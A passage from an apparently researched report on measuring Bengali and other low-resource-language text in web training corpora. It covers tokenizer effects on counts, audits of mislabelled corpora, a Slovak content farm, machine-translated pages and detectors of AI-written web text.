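Using the same unit everywhere would still leave large differences. Oepen and colleagues counted tokens in four corpora using the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3. Ukrainian had 81 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, 60 billion in HPLT 2.0, 49 billion in FineWeb2 and 31 billion in MADLAD-400, an older Google corpus. The corpora drew on different crawls, extracted text differently and removed different amounts of it. For Norwegian, though, HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2 have nearly the same amount, 52 and 53 billion tokens. A count of Bengali from any one corpus could easily be half or double what another team would get from much the same web.

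Bengali's percentage also depends on which total is used. Bengali makes up 0.44% of FineWeb2 by bytes and 0.30% by documents. Both figures leave out English, which Hugging Face publishes separately as FineWeb. Adding FineWeb's 24 billion English documents lowers Bengali's share of documents to 0.05%. Part of that drop comes from uneven deduplication. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that Common Crawl visited in ten different years can appear ten times, while FineWeb2 removes Bengali duplicates across all crawls. HPLT 3.0 also deduplicates English less strictly than Bengali. In both collections, Bengali's share of the distinct text is probably higher than its share of the total.

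### Tokens

Token counts matter most for language models because developers measure training in tokens. Tokens are also the least comparable of these units. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments. If a word is not in that vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary.

Penedo and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per word on Wikipedia text for nine tokenizers. Five of them are shown here.

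| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v3 | 32,768 | 1.45 | 4.99 | 9.83 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 1.40 | 2.71 | 10.11 |
| Command-R | 255,000 | 1.35 | 3.39 | 9.74 |
| Gemma | 256,000 | 1.31 | 2.22 | 3.51 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 2.10 |

The number of tokens per English word hardly changes from one tokenizer to the next. Telugu, a language of southern India with its own script, takes about 10 tokens per word with Llama 3 but 2.1 with BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Command-R has a slightly larger vocabulary than BLOOM but needs more than four times as many tokens for Telugu, so a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee a low count. The difference presumably depends on how much Telugu text the developers used to build the vocabulary.

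Results for one Indian language are a poor guide to another. Llama 3 uses 2.7 tokens per Hindi word, while Bhowmik and colleagues measured 7.9 per Bengali word. FinePDFs has 8.26 billion Hindi tokens and 8.01 billion Bengali tokens. If those are Llama 3 tokens, the Hindi part has about 3 billion words and the Bengali part about 1 billion.

The number of tokens in FineWeb2's 6.15 billion Bengali words depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3's averages 7.9 tokens per word, for a total of 48.6 billion. The recent Mistral tokenizer that Bhowmik and colleagues tested averages 4.0, for a total of 24.6 billion. Penedo and colleagues did not measure Bengali, but if BLOOM's tokens-per-word figure lies between those for Hindi and Telugu, the total would be 10 to 13 billion. The Llama 3 total is plausible, since dividing 87 gigabytes by 48.6 billion tokens gives 1.8 bytes per token. That is less than one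 Bengali character, as expected of a tokenizer that breaks Bengali into fragments.

The choice of tokenizer also changes Bengali's share of a corpus. If a developer combined these 6.15 billion words with a trillion words of English, Bengali would make up 0.6% of the words, but about 0.8% of the tokens with BLOOM's tokenizer and 3.4% with Llama 3's. A high token share can therefore result from a tokenizer that handles the language badly rather than from a large amount of text.

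Sangraha's token counts can't be converted to words with any confidence, because the AIKosh table does not list a tokenizer. The 10.6 billion verified tokens would be 1.3 billion words at Llama 3's rate and as many as 6.7 billion at BLOOM's rate for Hindi. So the verified part of Sangraha could be much smaller than FineWeb2's Bengali section or slightly larger.

### Bengali in PDFs, books and speech

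Most corpora built from web pages skip PDFs, which are costly to process. Common Crawl cuts many of them off, so Hugging Face had to download those again. It used image recognition to read both the re-downloaded files and scans, and took the text directly from the rest. For nearly empty pages, the image model often generated text that wasn't there, so the company used another model to find and remove those pages. Hugging Face could not identify the language of 17 million documents, which contain 47.7 billion tokens, six times the Bengali total.

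Some of that unidentified text may be Bengali. Many older Bengali documents use fonts that store each letter under the code of a Latin one. The pages look normal, but the extracted text is a string of Latin letters and symbols that no identifier would label as Bengali. Image recognition would avoid the problem, but for files that Common Crawl had stored whole, Hugging Face used it only when a classifier judged that the text could not be extracted directly. Files with these fonts do contain extractable text.

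Mislabeled text can also raise a language's count. FinePDFs reports 6.0 billion tokens of Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, more than it reports for Tamil or Urdu. Dagbani has far less written text than either, so most of these tokens are almost certainly not Dagbani.

Sangraha is the only one of the four Bengali collections that includes speech, which it takes from transcripts of videos, podcasts, films and courses. Its verified part combines these transcripts with text from websites and PDFs, so the published table doesn't show how much each source contributes. None of these counts includes printed books that nobody has scanned and put online. Given Bengali's long literary history, those books could contain a great deal of text, although a model can't have learned from a book that no developer obtained.

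### Bengali under another label

The Bengali totals in FineWeb2 and HPLT count documents that an identifier labelled as mainly Bengali. Oepen and colleagues also labelled the individual segments inside HPLT 3.0's documents. In the Bengali part, 95% of segments were labelled Bengali, one of the highest figures for any language, probably because so few languages share the script. It is harder to tell how much Bengali is inside documents labelled English or Hindi. In HPLT 3.0, 94% of the segments in a sample of English documents were labelled English, and 87% of the segments in Hindi documents were labelled Hindi. The remaining segments include names, web addresses and other short pieces that identifiers often mislabel, so they can't all be foreign text. But the English part has 16 trillion tokens, so if one token in 100,000 were Bengali, the Bengali total would be missing 160 million tokens.

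The ten documents shown under English on Hugging Face's page for FinePDFs give some idea of how this happens. When applied to whole documents, the language identifier assigned five of them to other languages, two to Bulgarian and one each to Catalan, Arabic and Afrikaans. The Catalan document is a two-page university letter with one page labelled Catalan and the other English. Its Catalan score was 0.98 on the whole text but just under 0.5 when averaged over the pages, and it was filed under English. One of the Bulgarian documents is a 13,210-token manual for a ceramic hob. Ten documents are far too few for an estimate, and nothing suggests that they are a random sample. But PDFs that repeat their content in two languages are common, and Hugging Face mentions legal transcripts, manuals and academic papers. It suggests that anyone who wants text in one language should keep only documents with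 more than half of their pages in that language.

Bengali probably has many documents of this kind, because both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal publish official documents in Bengali and English.

### Romanised Bengali

Bengali typed in Latin letters is the largest gap in these figures, or at least the least understood. The Bengali rows for FineWeb2 and FinePDFs cover only text in Bengali script. Sangraha contains romanised text, but a program generated it from machine translations, so its volume doesn't show how much romanised Bengali people write. Its spelling is also probably more regular than in text people type.

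FineWeb2 provides a rough upper limit on how much of its text is labelled as romanised Bengali. Penedo and colleagues list the 80 largest combinations of language and script, and romanised Bengali is not among them. The smallest entry on the list is 2.39 gigabytes, so any separate section for romanised Bengali must be smaller than that. Swahili, which is also written in Latin letters, takes 5.4 bytes per word in FineWeb2. At that rate, 2.39 gigabytes would hold about 440 million words, equal to 7% of the corpus's total in Bengali script. The limit applies only to text that an identifier recognised as romanised Bengali, and people could have written far more in comments and posts.

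What happens to the rest depends on the language identifier. OpenLID's training text included no Indian languages in Latin letters, and the version used for HPLT 3.0 added data for only four varieties: Dari, South Azerbaijani, Asturian and Paraguayan Guaraní. Later filters can also remove romanised Bengali that gets the wrong label. FineWeb2's test for common words, for example, would often remove a romanised Bengali page labelled Indonesian.

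Romanised Bengali also looks smaller than the same text in Bengali script when measured in bytes or tokens. In Bengali script, 100 million words take up 1.4 gigabytes and 790 million Llama 3 tokens. If romanised Bengali used as many bytes and tokens per word as Swahili, the same words would take up 0.54 gigabytes and about 207 million tokens. A corpus with equal numbers of Bengali words in each script would then have almost four times as many tokens in Bengali script. The actual rates for romanised Bengali may differ from Swahili's, but they are almost certainly lower than those for Bengali script.

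### From a corpus to a model

A corpus table shows how much text is available for training, before developers decide how much weight to give each part. HPLT 3.0 is sorted into six quality levels, so developers can take only the best documents. If a developer used FineWeb2's Bengali text ten times and everything else once, Bengali's share of the bytes would rise from 0.44% to 4.2%.

This makes it hard to interpret a share that a developer publishes for a finished model, such as the 0.026% in Google's paper on PaLM. Readers would need to know which tokenizer and identifier produced the number, and whether the developer counted before or after repeating text. They would also need to know whether the identifier checked for Bengali within documents labelled English, and whether it could recognise Bengali written in Latin letters. Anyone can download an open corpus and count again. The companies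 behind the leading commercial models don't release their training corpora, so outsiders can't check the shares those companies publish or work out the ones they withhold.

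## What native readers find in corpora labelled as low-resource

The most direct way to check a published count of Hawaiian or Shona text is to read some of it. Since 2020 researchers have read samples from several hundred corpora. Some were almost perfect, and others contained no text in the labelled language. The readers were not always native speakers, and the larger audits covered only 20 to 100 items per language, so the audits are better for finding large faults than for measuring small ones.

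### An audit of 205 corpora

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited five collections then used to build multilingual models. OSCAR and mC4 contain web text sorted by language. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentence pairs in two languages that should be translations of each other. Each collection is divided into corpora for one language or language pair. The team chose 205 of these corpora and took 100 random lines from each, or every line if there were fewer.

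One volunteer judged each line. A line counted as correct if it was in the right language, even if it was only a two-word phrase or boilerplate. A sentence pair also had to be a fair translation. The volunteers marked everything else as a wrong translation, the wrong language or "not language", which covered things like part numbers and garbled characters. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper limit on quality, so they asked the volunteers to be forgiving.

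| Corpus | Languages or pairs read | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | – | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | – | 16% | 11% | 93% |

All the columns except the last give every language equal weight. On that basis 72% of mC4 is correct, but weighting by size raises the figure to 93%, which helps explain why builders had not noticed the problem. More than 63% of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, where the data is nearly perfect. The equal-weight averages probably make the collections look somewhat worse than they were, because the team deliberately included at least the ten smallest languages in each collection, and smaller corpora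 tended to be worse.

Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines. Seven of these were in OSCAR and held only 207 sentences in total. Another seven were in CCAligned, including one with 5.6 million sentence pairs labelled as romanised Arabic. A volunteer checked 100 of those pairs and found that none were correct and 96 were not language. A sample of 100 with nothing correct is still consistent with up to about 3% correct text, so that corpus could contain more than 150,000 good pairs, but finding them would take a lot of work.

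Romanised text was generally poor in quality. The volunteers found CCAligned's Urdu 100% correct in its usual script and 0.5% correct in Latin letters. Of its 3.8 million romanised Hindi pairs, 1% were correct. In mC4, 13% of the romanised Japanese was correct, and the rest included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. The audit did not include romanised Bengali, but these results are a good reason to distrust any large count of it that nobody has checked by reading the text.

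The team also found 83 language codes that were non-standard or wrong, 70 of them in JW300, a sixth collection taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. JW300's 48 sign-language corpora contained text in English, Spanish and other large languages. Its "Zambian Sign Language" translations paired English sentences with copies of themselves, probably because the pages had videos with a sign-language interpreter. In OSCAR, the text under the code for Tosk Albanian was in Alemannic, a group of German dialects. The same mistake affected other corpora and tools that relied on Wikipedia's codes.

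The volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages. For languages that none of them knew, they used dictionaries and searched the web for the page a sentence had come from. To test this approach, the team compared non-speakers' labels with proficient speakers' labels for ten CCAligned languages. On average, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara, a language of Mali. Bambara was easy to judge because only 6% of its lines were correct. People who don't know a language can evidently recognise when most of a corpus is wrong, but they are less reliable when its quality is mixed.

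### Bengali, Marathi and the languages inside "Shona"

The audit covers Bengali only in mC4, where 93 of the 100 sampled lines were correct. Of those, 86 were normal sentences, six were boilerplate and one was a short phrase. Given the sample size, the true share of correct lines is probably between 86% and 97%. The table compares Bengali with some other mC4 languages.

| Label in mC4 | Entries | Correct | Wrong language | Not language |
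|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 7.4 million | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Marathi | 7.8 million | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Hindi | 18.5 million | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Nepali | 2.9 million | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Luxembourgish | 2.7 million | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| Shona | 326,000 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Hawaiian | 84,000 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Yoruba | 46,000 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

Size alone does not explain these results. mC4 has about as much Marathi as Bengali, but half of the Marathi lines were in another language. One likely reason is that Marathi shares the Devanagari script with Hindi and Nepali, while few languages share Bengali's. Yoruba did better than Hindi despite having the fewest entries in the table.

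The mC4 corpora labelled Shona and Hawaiian show hidden text most clearly, because they contain languages that mC4's identifier, CLD3, had no label for. Much of the "Shona" is Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, a language of Ghana. A model trained on mC4 would therefore have been trained on some Kinyarwanda and Twi, although neither is on mC4's list of languages.

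The volunteers found the Twi only because they were reading text labelled "Hawaiian", and they would almost certainly have missed it among English pages. If one "English" document in 100,000 were really in Bengali, someone would have to read about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Reading samples therefore measures precision but gives very little information about recall. The samples suggest reducing mC4's Bengali count by about 7%, but they can't be used to estimate how much Bengali to add from other parts of the corpus.

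### Twenty documents per language

Kreutzer and colleagues warned of "representation washing", in which long lists of languages give a false impression of progress. They recommended that builders read samples of a corpus before releasing it. Two years later, a Google team that included several of the same people followed this advice with *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), a corpus that began with 498 languages and ended with 419.

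Before reading anything in detail, the team applied an automatic filter that removed every document with fewer than five sentences or with more than 20% "questionable" sentences. A sentence was questionable if, for example, it was very short or very long, or its language label differed from the document's. That last test will also have removed many genuine bilingual documents. A page that is two-thirds Bengali and one-third English would fail even if every sentence were labelled correctly. The filtered version of MADLAD-400 therefore probably contains less mixed-language text than the web pages it came from.

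Two authors looked at 20 documents for each language, although they did not speak most of the languages. If the text was unfamiliar, they searched the web for a few of its sentences and looked for clues on the site. They kept a language if most of its documents were plausibly in that language, and dropped it if most were noise or if there were 20 documents or fewer. They dropped 79 languages. Five corpora had the wrong language label, so the team renamed them or merged them with the right ones. Native speakers of the same or related languages checked six more that looked suspicious.

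Checking 20 documents is enough to show that a corpus is mostly rubbish, but can easily miss smaller faults. Even if all 20 are fine, as much as 14% of the corpus could be in the wrong language. The team acknowledges that this "is not a high quality bar".

Their notes do show what kinds of text small corpora contain. For 141 of the 498 languages, a significant amount of the text came from the Bible, and for 37 it came from the Jehovah's Witnesses. Many texts in South and Southeast Asian scripts had a stray space before the virama, a sign that removes the vowel from a consonant. The team corrected this in about 40 languages, including Bengali. Each stray space splits a word in two, which would have inflated word counts.

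The cleaning removed a far larger share of documents from small languages than from large ones. It cut the whole corpus roughly in half, from 7.8 billion documents to 4.0 billion, but the median language went from 27,000 documents to 1,700. Some of the removed documents were probably genuine, but the team did not measure how many.

FineWeb2, which Penedo and colleagues released two years after MADLAD-400, fixed several of the faults found in the 2021 audit. GlotLID covers more languages, which should mean fewer cases like the Kinyarwanda in "Shona". It also has labels for common kinds of noise, such as badly extracted PDFs and text decoded with the wrong character set, which would otherwise be labelled as a language. Confusion between closely related languages was harder to fix.

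### False positives in FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues report that text from a large related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To find the affected languages, they made lists of words that belong almost exclusively to one language. They gave each word *t* an affinity for each language *l*:

affinity(t, l) = occurrences of t in language l / occurrences of t in all languages

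A word went on a language's list if its affinity, calculated from the text used to train GlotLID, was above 0.85. The team then calculated a contamination score for each language, which was the share of 10,000 documents labelled as that language that contained no word from its list. Most of the roughly 1,900 languages scored very low, but about a third scored above 10%.

For that third, the team removed documents that contained no listed word, unless the web address included a clue such as the language's name or code. This exception mostly helped languages with short word lists, such as Nigerian Pidgin. For example, a BBC page with "pidgin" in its address could stay even if it contained no word from the list.

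Native speakers then labelled 2,000 random documents in each of three languages: Gilaki, spoken in northern Iran, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic.

| Language | Correct before the filter | Correct after the filter | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. For Gilaki, the percentages correspond to 42 genuine documents out of 2,000. The filter kept 40 of those 42, along with 107 documents in other languages. For Moroccan Arabic, it kept 31 genuine documents and more than 700 others. Penedo and colleagues blame GlotLID's training data, which they say represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

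The Moroccan Arabic figures also suggest that the contamination score can be much too low. The filter removed about 63% of the sample, but native speakers had rejected 98% of it. A document needs only one listed word to pass, and a long page in Standard Arabic can easily contain one. The true share of languages with more than 10% contamination could therefore be well above a third, although the score could be too high for languages with very short word lists.

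FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents and 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more documents than it lists for Telugu. If only 4.1% of those documents are genuine Moroccan Arabic, the corpus has about 98,000 documents and perhaps 35 million words of it, and the published figures are too high by a factor of 24.

The last column of the table shows how many correctly labelled documents survived the filter. It does not include Gilaki pages that GlotLID labelled as Persian, because the native speakers saw only documents labelled as Gilaki.

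Errors can pass from one tool to the next, as happened with Dagbani, the language of northern Ghana with an implausibly large share of FinePDFs. GlotLID had labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, most of it English and German. FineWeb2's filter, which checks for common words of the language, should have removed nearly all of this. But the team had taken its word list from Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list included English words. After the team removed the English articles and made a new list, the same filter discarded more than 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

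### Bible and Wikipedia pages

Even when the label is right, the text may come from very few sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Penedo and colleagues identified the Bible and Wikipedia sites that appeared most often in its smaller corpora and counted the documents from them. In 1,320 of the combinations, or 70%, these sites supplied more than half of the documents, most of them Bible text. The real share of religious text is probably higher, since a church site that publishes in only one language is unlikely to be among the most common sites.

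Many of these corpora are also tiny. About a third of the 1,868 combinations have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000. Bengali, by contrast, has 15 million documents.

The 70% figure partly reflects what people publish online in small languages and partly the Bible text used to train GlotLID. If that training makes GlotLID miss everyday writing, FineWeb2 undercounts these languages, and readers could not detect the undercount from the Bible pages it did collect.

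A corpus with many Bibles also contains a large amount of parallel text that nobody deliberately added, because the same verses appear in hundreds of languages, usually with the same numbering. Most of the translations are in separate documents.

### A content farm in Slovak

Audits of single languages can go deeper. In 2026, Signoroni and Rychlý audited corpora of Lombard, a language of northern Italy, and Tatariya and colleagues audited non-English Wikipedias. The Dagbani case shows why the quality of Wikipedias matters well beyond Wikipedia. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) reported on the 26.5 million documents in a version of FineWeb2's Slovak section.

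The team used an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to look for systematic faults. The agent could run statistics on the whole corpus but could read at most 300 documents per run. Whenever it found a suspicious group of pages, it wrote a rule that selected them, such as "every page on this hosting service". Three runs produced seven rules. A native speaker then judged 12 to 21 documents for each rule, mixed with documents from other sources, without knowing how the team had chosen them. A document counted as defective if it was junk or if it was in Czech, a mixture of Czech and Slovak, or another language.

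The largest group was a content farm, a network of machine-made pages that exist to attract search traffic. It had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus, on free subdomains of Firebase, a Google hosting service. The pages combined fragments about finance, cryptocurrency and news, and some switched to Czech or Slovenian partway through. They averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so they made up 12.3% of all words. The native speaker judged 14 of the 19 sampled pages defective.

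FineWeb2's usual checks were unlikely to catch the farm, because GlotLID gave its pages an average score of 0.98 for Slovak and none of them belonged to a large group of near-duplicates. Even with stricter settings, 87% of the farm's pages would have passed. The farm hardly existed before 2022, but it made up 39% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. Some of its addresses contain Swedish words, which suggests that its operators also targeted other languages.

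An audit like the one in 2021 might have missed the farm too, because Kreutzer and colleagues mainly checked whether text was in the right language, and they counted boilerplate as correct. A sample of 20 documents, the size used for MADLAD-400, would have had about a one in three chance of containing no page from the farm.

Czech was a much smaller problem. Three other language identifiers agreed that 44,251 of the "Slovak" documents, or 0.17%, were Czech. The native speaker found 17 of the 21 sampled documents defective. Many came from shops that sell in both countries and reuse their Czech product descriptions. When the rule excluded pages from the content farm, only nine of 17 were defective, partly because all three identifiers tend to mistake informal Slovak written without accents for Czech.

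The rule probably misses some Czech as well. Šuppa and colleagues tested it on a set of deliberately difficult sentences, and it identified 256 of the 491 that were clearly Czech. Those sentences had a median length of only 24 characters, and whole documents should be easier to identify. Even if the rule missed half of the Czech documents, Czech would make up well under 1% of the corpus.

The native speaker's labels did not support one of the agent's findings. The agent had reported that 73,835 pages on sites whose addresses begin with "slo." were a content farm of articles machine-translated from Russian, because the addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters. The native speaker judged only one of 14 of these pages defective, about the same rate as in a random sample (two of 25). But the native speaker did not see the addresses and could accept a decent translation as useful text,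 so the pages may still be machine translations.

Partway through the audit, the team clarified that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to carry links, keywords or advertising. Twelve of the 14 labels for the "slo." pages predate that clarification, but the native speaker reviewed them afterwards and left them unchanged. The rates for individual rules are rough because the audit has only 255 labels, all from one person. For the content farm, the true share of defective pages could be anywhere from 51% to 88%.

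The agent was not essential for finding the faults. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model four fixed samples of 300 documents, and it found the content farm from three of them. The best sample, made up of documents with low language scores, produced more confirmed rules than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost. The agent added an exact count of the pages each rule affected. Anyone can now run the rules on a new crawl in about a second.

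Applying all seven rules, including the unsupported one, would remove 6.1% of the documents and 16.3% of the words. Slovak therefore probably leads Bengali by less in usable text than in FineWeb2's word counts, unless the Bengali section has a comparable amount of spam.

### Whether noise matters for training

A corpus with many faults can still train a useful model. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) tested this for Basque in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* They built a corpus, EusCrawl, from websites chosen for their good content. It was about the same size as the Basque sections of mC4 and CC-100, and readers rated it higher, but models trained on it did no better on tests of language understanding. The team concluded that the amount of text and the range of subjects mattered more than its quality, and suggested that building bigger and more varied corpora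 might be more worthwhile than building cleaner ones.

They limit this conclusion to one language and to tests of understanding, and say that quality may matter more when a model has to write. Basque may also be unusually easy to identify, because it has no close relatives to confuse it with. In the 2021 audit, all 100 Basque lines from OSCAR were correct. If the Basque in mC4 and CC-100 was similar, the experiment compared good Basque with mediocre Basque, and its result may not apply to a corpus of "Moroccan Arabic" that is 96% something else.

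Kreutzer and colleagues found some evidence that wrong text does harm. For 21 languages, they compared their audit results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.44 between translation quality and the share of correct text, and 0.66 between translation quality and corpus size. It was highest, at 0.73, when they multiplied share by size to estimate the amount of correct text. A large corpus with some noise can contain more correct text than a small clean one. With only 21 languages these numbers are imprecise, but they fit the Basque result reasonably well.

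Penedo and colleagues found similar evidence in the experiments they ran to set their confidence thresholds. They gave each model a combined test score, where 0 means guessing. For Swahili, discarding the 70% of the text with the lowest confidence scores raised the test score from 8.8 to 11.6. For Hindi, discarding 10% made almost no difference (9.7 to 9.8), and discarding half lowered the score to 8.7. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they make sense if much of the text labelled Swahili was not Swahili, while most of the low-scoring Hindi was real Hindi that a model could learn from.

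## Translated and machine-written pages

A page can be in grammatical Bengali, carry the right label and satisfy a native reader even though no Bengali speaker wrote it. A hotel chain may machine-translate its English website, a blog plug-in may offer every post in 40 languages, and a content farm like the Slovak one may publish pages generated by a language model. Audits that check only whether text is in the right language will pass most of these pages.

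For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 random documents per language and mark any "unnatural" text. That category included "very obvious machine translation", but also word lists for search engines and pages of boilerplate, so there is no separate figure for translations. It also leaves out good machine translations, which readers can't easily spot.

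### The same sentence in many languages

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked instead for sentences that appear in many languages at once. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. Its builders had used a program called LASER to pair sentences by meaning, and had scored the strength of each match. Briakou and colleagues later used a similar pairing method on PaLM's corpus.

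Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into larger groups, going through 10.9 billion pairs from the highest score to the lowest. If neither sentence was in a group yet, the pair started a new one. If one of them was already in a group, the other joined it. For example, if English "hello" was paired with both Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá", the three words formed one group. After the team removed near-duplicates, 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages remained, in 2.2 billion groups.

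About 57% of the sentences were "multi-way parallel", meaning that their group covered at least three languages. The table shows how the sentences differ by group size.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Length of English sentences | Translation quality score | English sentences classed as conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 104 characters | 74.5 | 22.5% |
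| 3–4 | 29.7% | 86 characters | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 71 characters | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 60 characters | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model that takes a sentence and its translation and predicts how a human would rate the translation. The team ran it on a million pairs per group size in each of eight translation directions, and the largest groups scored worst in all eight.

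Translated sentences in languages with little text tended to appear in more languages. The average was 8.6 languages for sentences in the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

Professional linguists classified 10,000 English sentences by topic. The team then searched the web for 100 of the conversational sentences from large groups. Most came from articles that required little effort or expertise to write, on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation. Thompson and colleagues concluded that someone had produced cheap articles in English, probably to earn advertising money, and had then machine-translated them in bulk.

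### How far the inference holds

The paper concludes that a large share of the web text in small languages is machine-translated. The argument is that sentences found in many languages are translated worse, so machines probably translated them. Most translated sentences in small languages are of this kind, so machines probably produced most of those translations. Translated sentences also make up a large share of all the sentences in those languages.

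The first step relies on averages, which factors other than machine translation could also lower. Two sentences can end up in the same group because each matched a third, even if they never matched each other. Such pairs must be more common in large groups, and they are probably worse translations. Some large groups also form without machine translation. Churches have had the Bible translated into hundreds of languages by hand, and a stock phrase such as "thank you very much" can appear on unrelated pages in eight languages. Religious sentences are only 5.4% of the largest groups, though, so Bibles can't explain much of the pattern.

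The evidence for the second step has a bigger gap, because the team measured quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. A company that pays human translators will usually order French and German before Assamese, so a sentence translated into a small language has normally been translated into several large ones already. Sentences in small languages would therefore belong to larger translation groups even if people did all the translating.

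The third step required the total number of sentences in each language, which the team had only for the 54 largest of the 90 languages. At least 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation. The team could not calculate this share for the 36 smallest languages, where the claim matters most. The matching method is also biased toward machine translation, because LASER places a sentence closer to machine output than to a human translation of it. Common Crawl may also over-represent translated pages, since it finds new pages by following links, and many sites link to their own versions in other languages.

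Even so, the conclusion is probably right for languages that translation programs supported at the time. The builders of ParaCrawl told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins discard most of the parallel text they collect in such low-resource languages. This evidence doesn't depend on LASER or on quality scores. The paper can't provide a percentage of machine-translated text for any one language, and it doesn't apply to languages that no translation program covered.

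### Detectors and how researchers test them

Pages that a language model writes from scratch have no counterpart in other languages, so finding them requires a detector, a program that judges from the wording whether a machine produced a text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran one on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 language models had written or edited text on 32.8% of pages wholly in English and 17.0% of pages with no English. In February 2023 the two shares were within a percentage point of each other.

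These are corrected figures, because the detector makes many mistakes. The team used an elaborate statistical model, but the basic correction is short. Let θ be the true share of machine-made pages, r the detector's recall (here the share of machine-made pages it flags) and f its false positive rate. The share of pages it flags is then

q = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

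To measure the false-positive rate f, the team used pages crawled before 2022, assumed that language models had written almost none of them, and counted every flag as an error. The detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. A stronger commercial detector supported the assumption, flagging two of 20,100 old pages, while the study's main detector flagged 1,593.

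The detector has low recall outside English, catching only 36.3% of known machine-written texts in a test set covering several languages. Models from around 2023 produced those texts, and 55.5% of the non-English pages in the study were in languages that no test set covered. If the detector flags 7% of pages and the false-positive rate f is 1%, a recall of 36.3% gives a true share of 17%. With the same flag rate, the true share would be 32% if recall for a particular language were 20%, and 9% if it were 70%. The published figure of 17.0% pools every language except English, so it is weak evidence about the share in Bengali.

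The study also can't count the older translations that Thompson and colleagues found, because it treated any machine-translated page from before 2022 that triggered the detector as a false positive. The commercial detector flagged almost nothing from those years, even though the web already had a lot of machine translation, so it presumably doesn't detect the output of older translation programs. The two studies therefore measure mostly different text, and a corpus can contain a lot of both.

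A flag is ambiguous for newer translations. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports more flagged articles in other languages than in English, the reverse of the pattern on the web as a whole. Some of those newspapers may have asked a model to write the articles, while others may only have had a reporter's English article translated.

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell human translations from machine translations in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. The human and machine versions were translated from the same sentences, which the detectors did not see. General-purpose language models did badly. On one Swahili test set, none of the three models tried was much better than guessing: GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones as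 machine-translated, Claude Opus 4 flagged 27% and 23%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25% and 27%.

Smaller models trained for the task did better, especially on longer passages. On the same Swahili set, their average recall for the two classes was about 65% for single sentences and 74% for passages of up to 300 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for Afrikaans was 97%. But the Swahili and Afrikaans tests used only translations from the four systems that also supplied the training examples. In English and Spanish, recall was 6 to 12 points lower on translations from three systems not used in training.

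If a detector at the Swahili level had 75% recall for both classes and a third of a corpus were machine-translated, filtering would discard a quarter of the human text and leave a corpus that was still 14% machine-translated. The result on real web pages could be better or worse. Yemanberhan and colleagues compared machine translations with human translations, and text composed in Swahili may be easier to recognise as human. But the web contains the output of far more than four systems, which could make machine translation harder to detect.

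### Wikipedias that few speakers wrote

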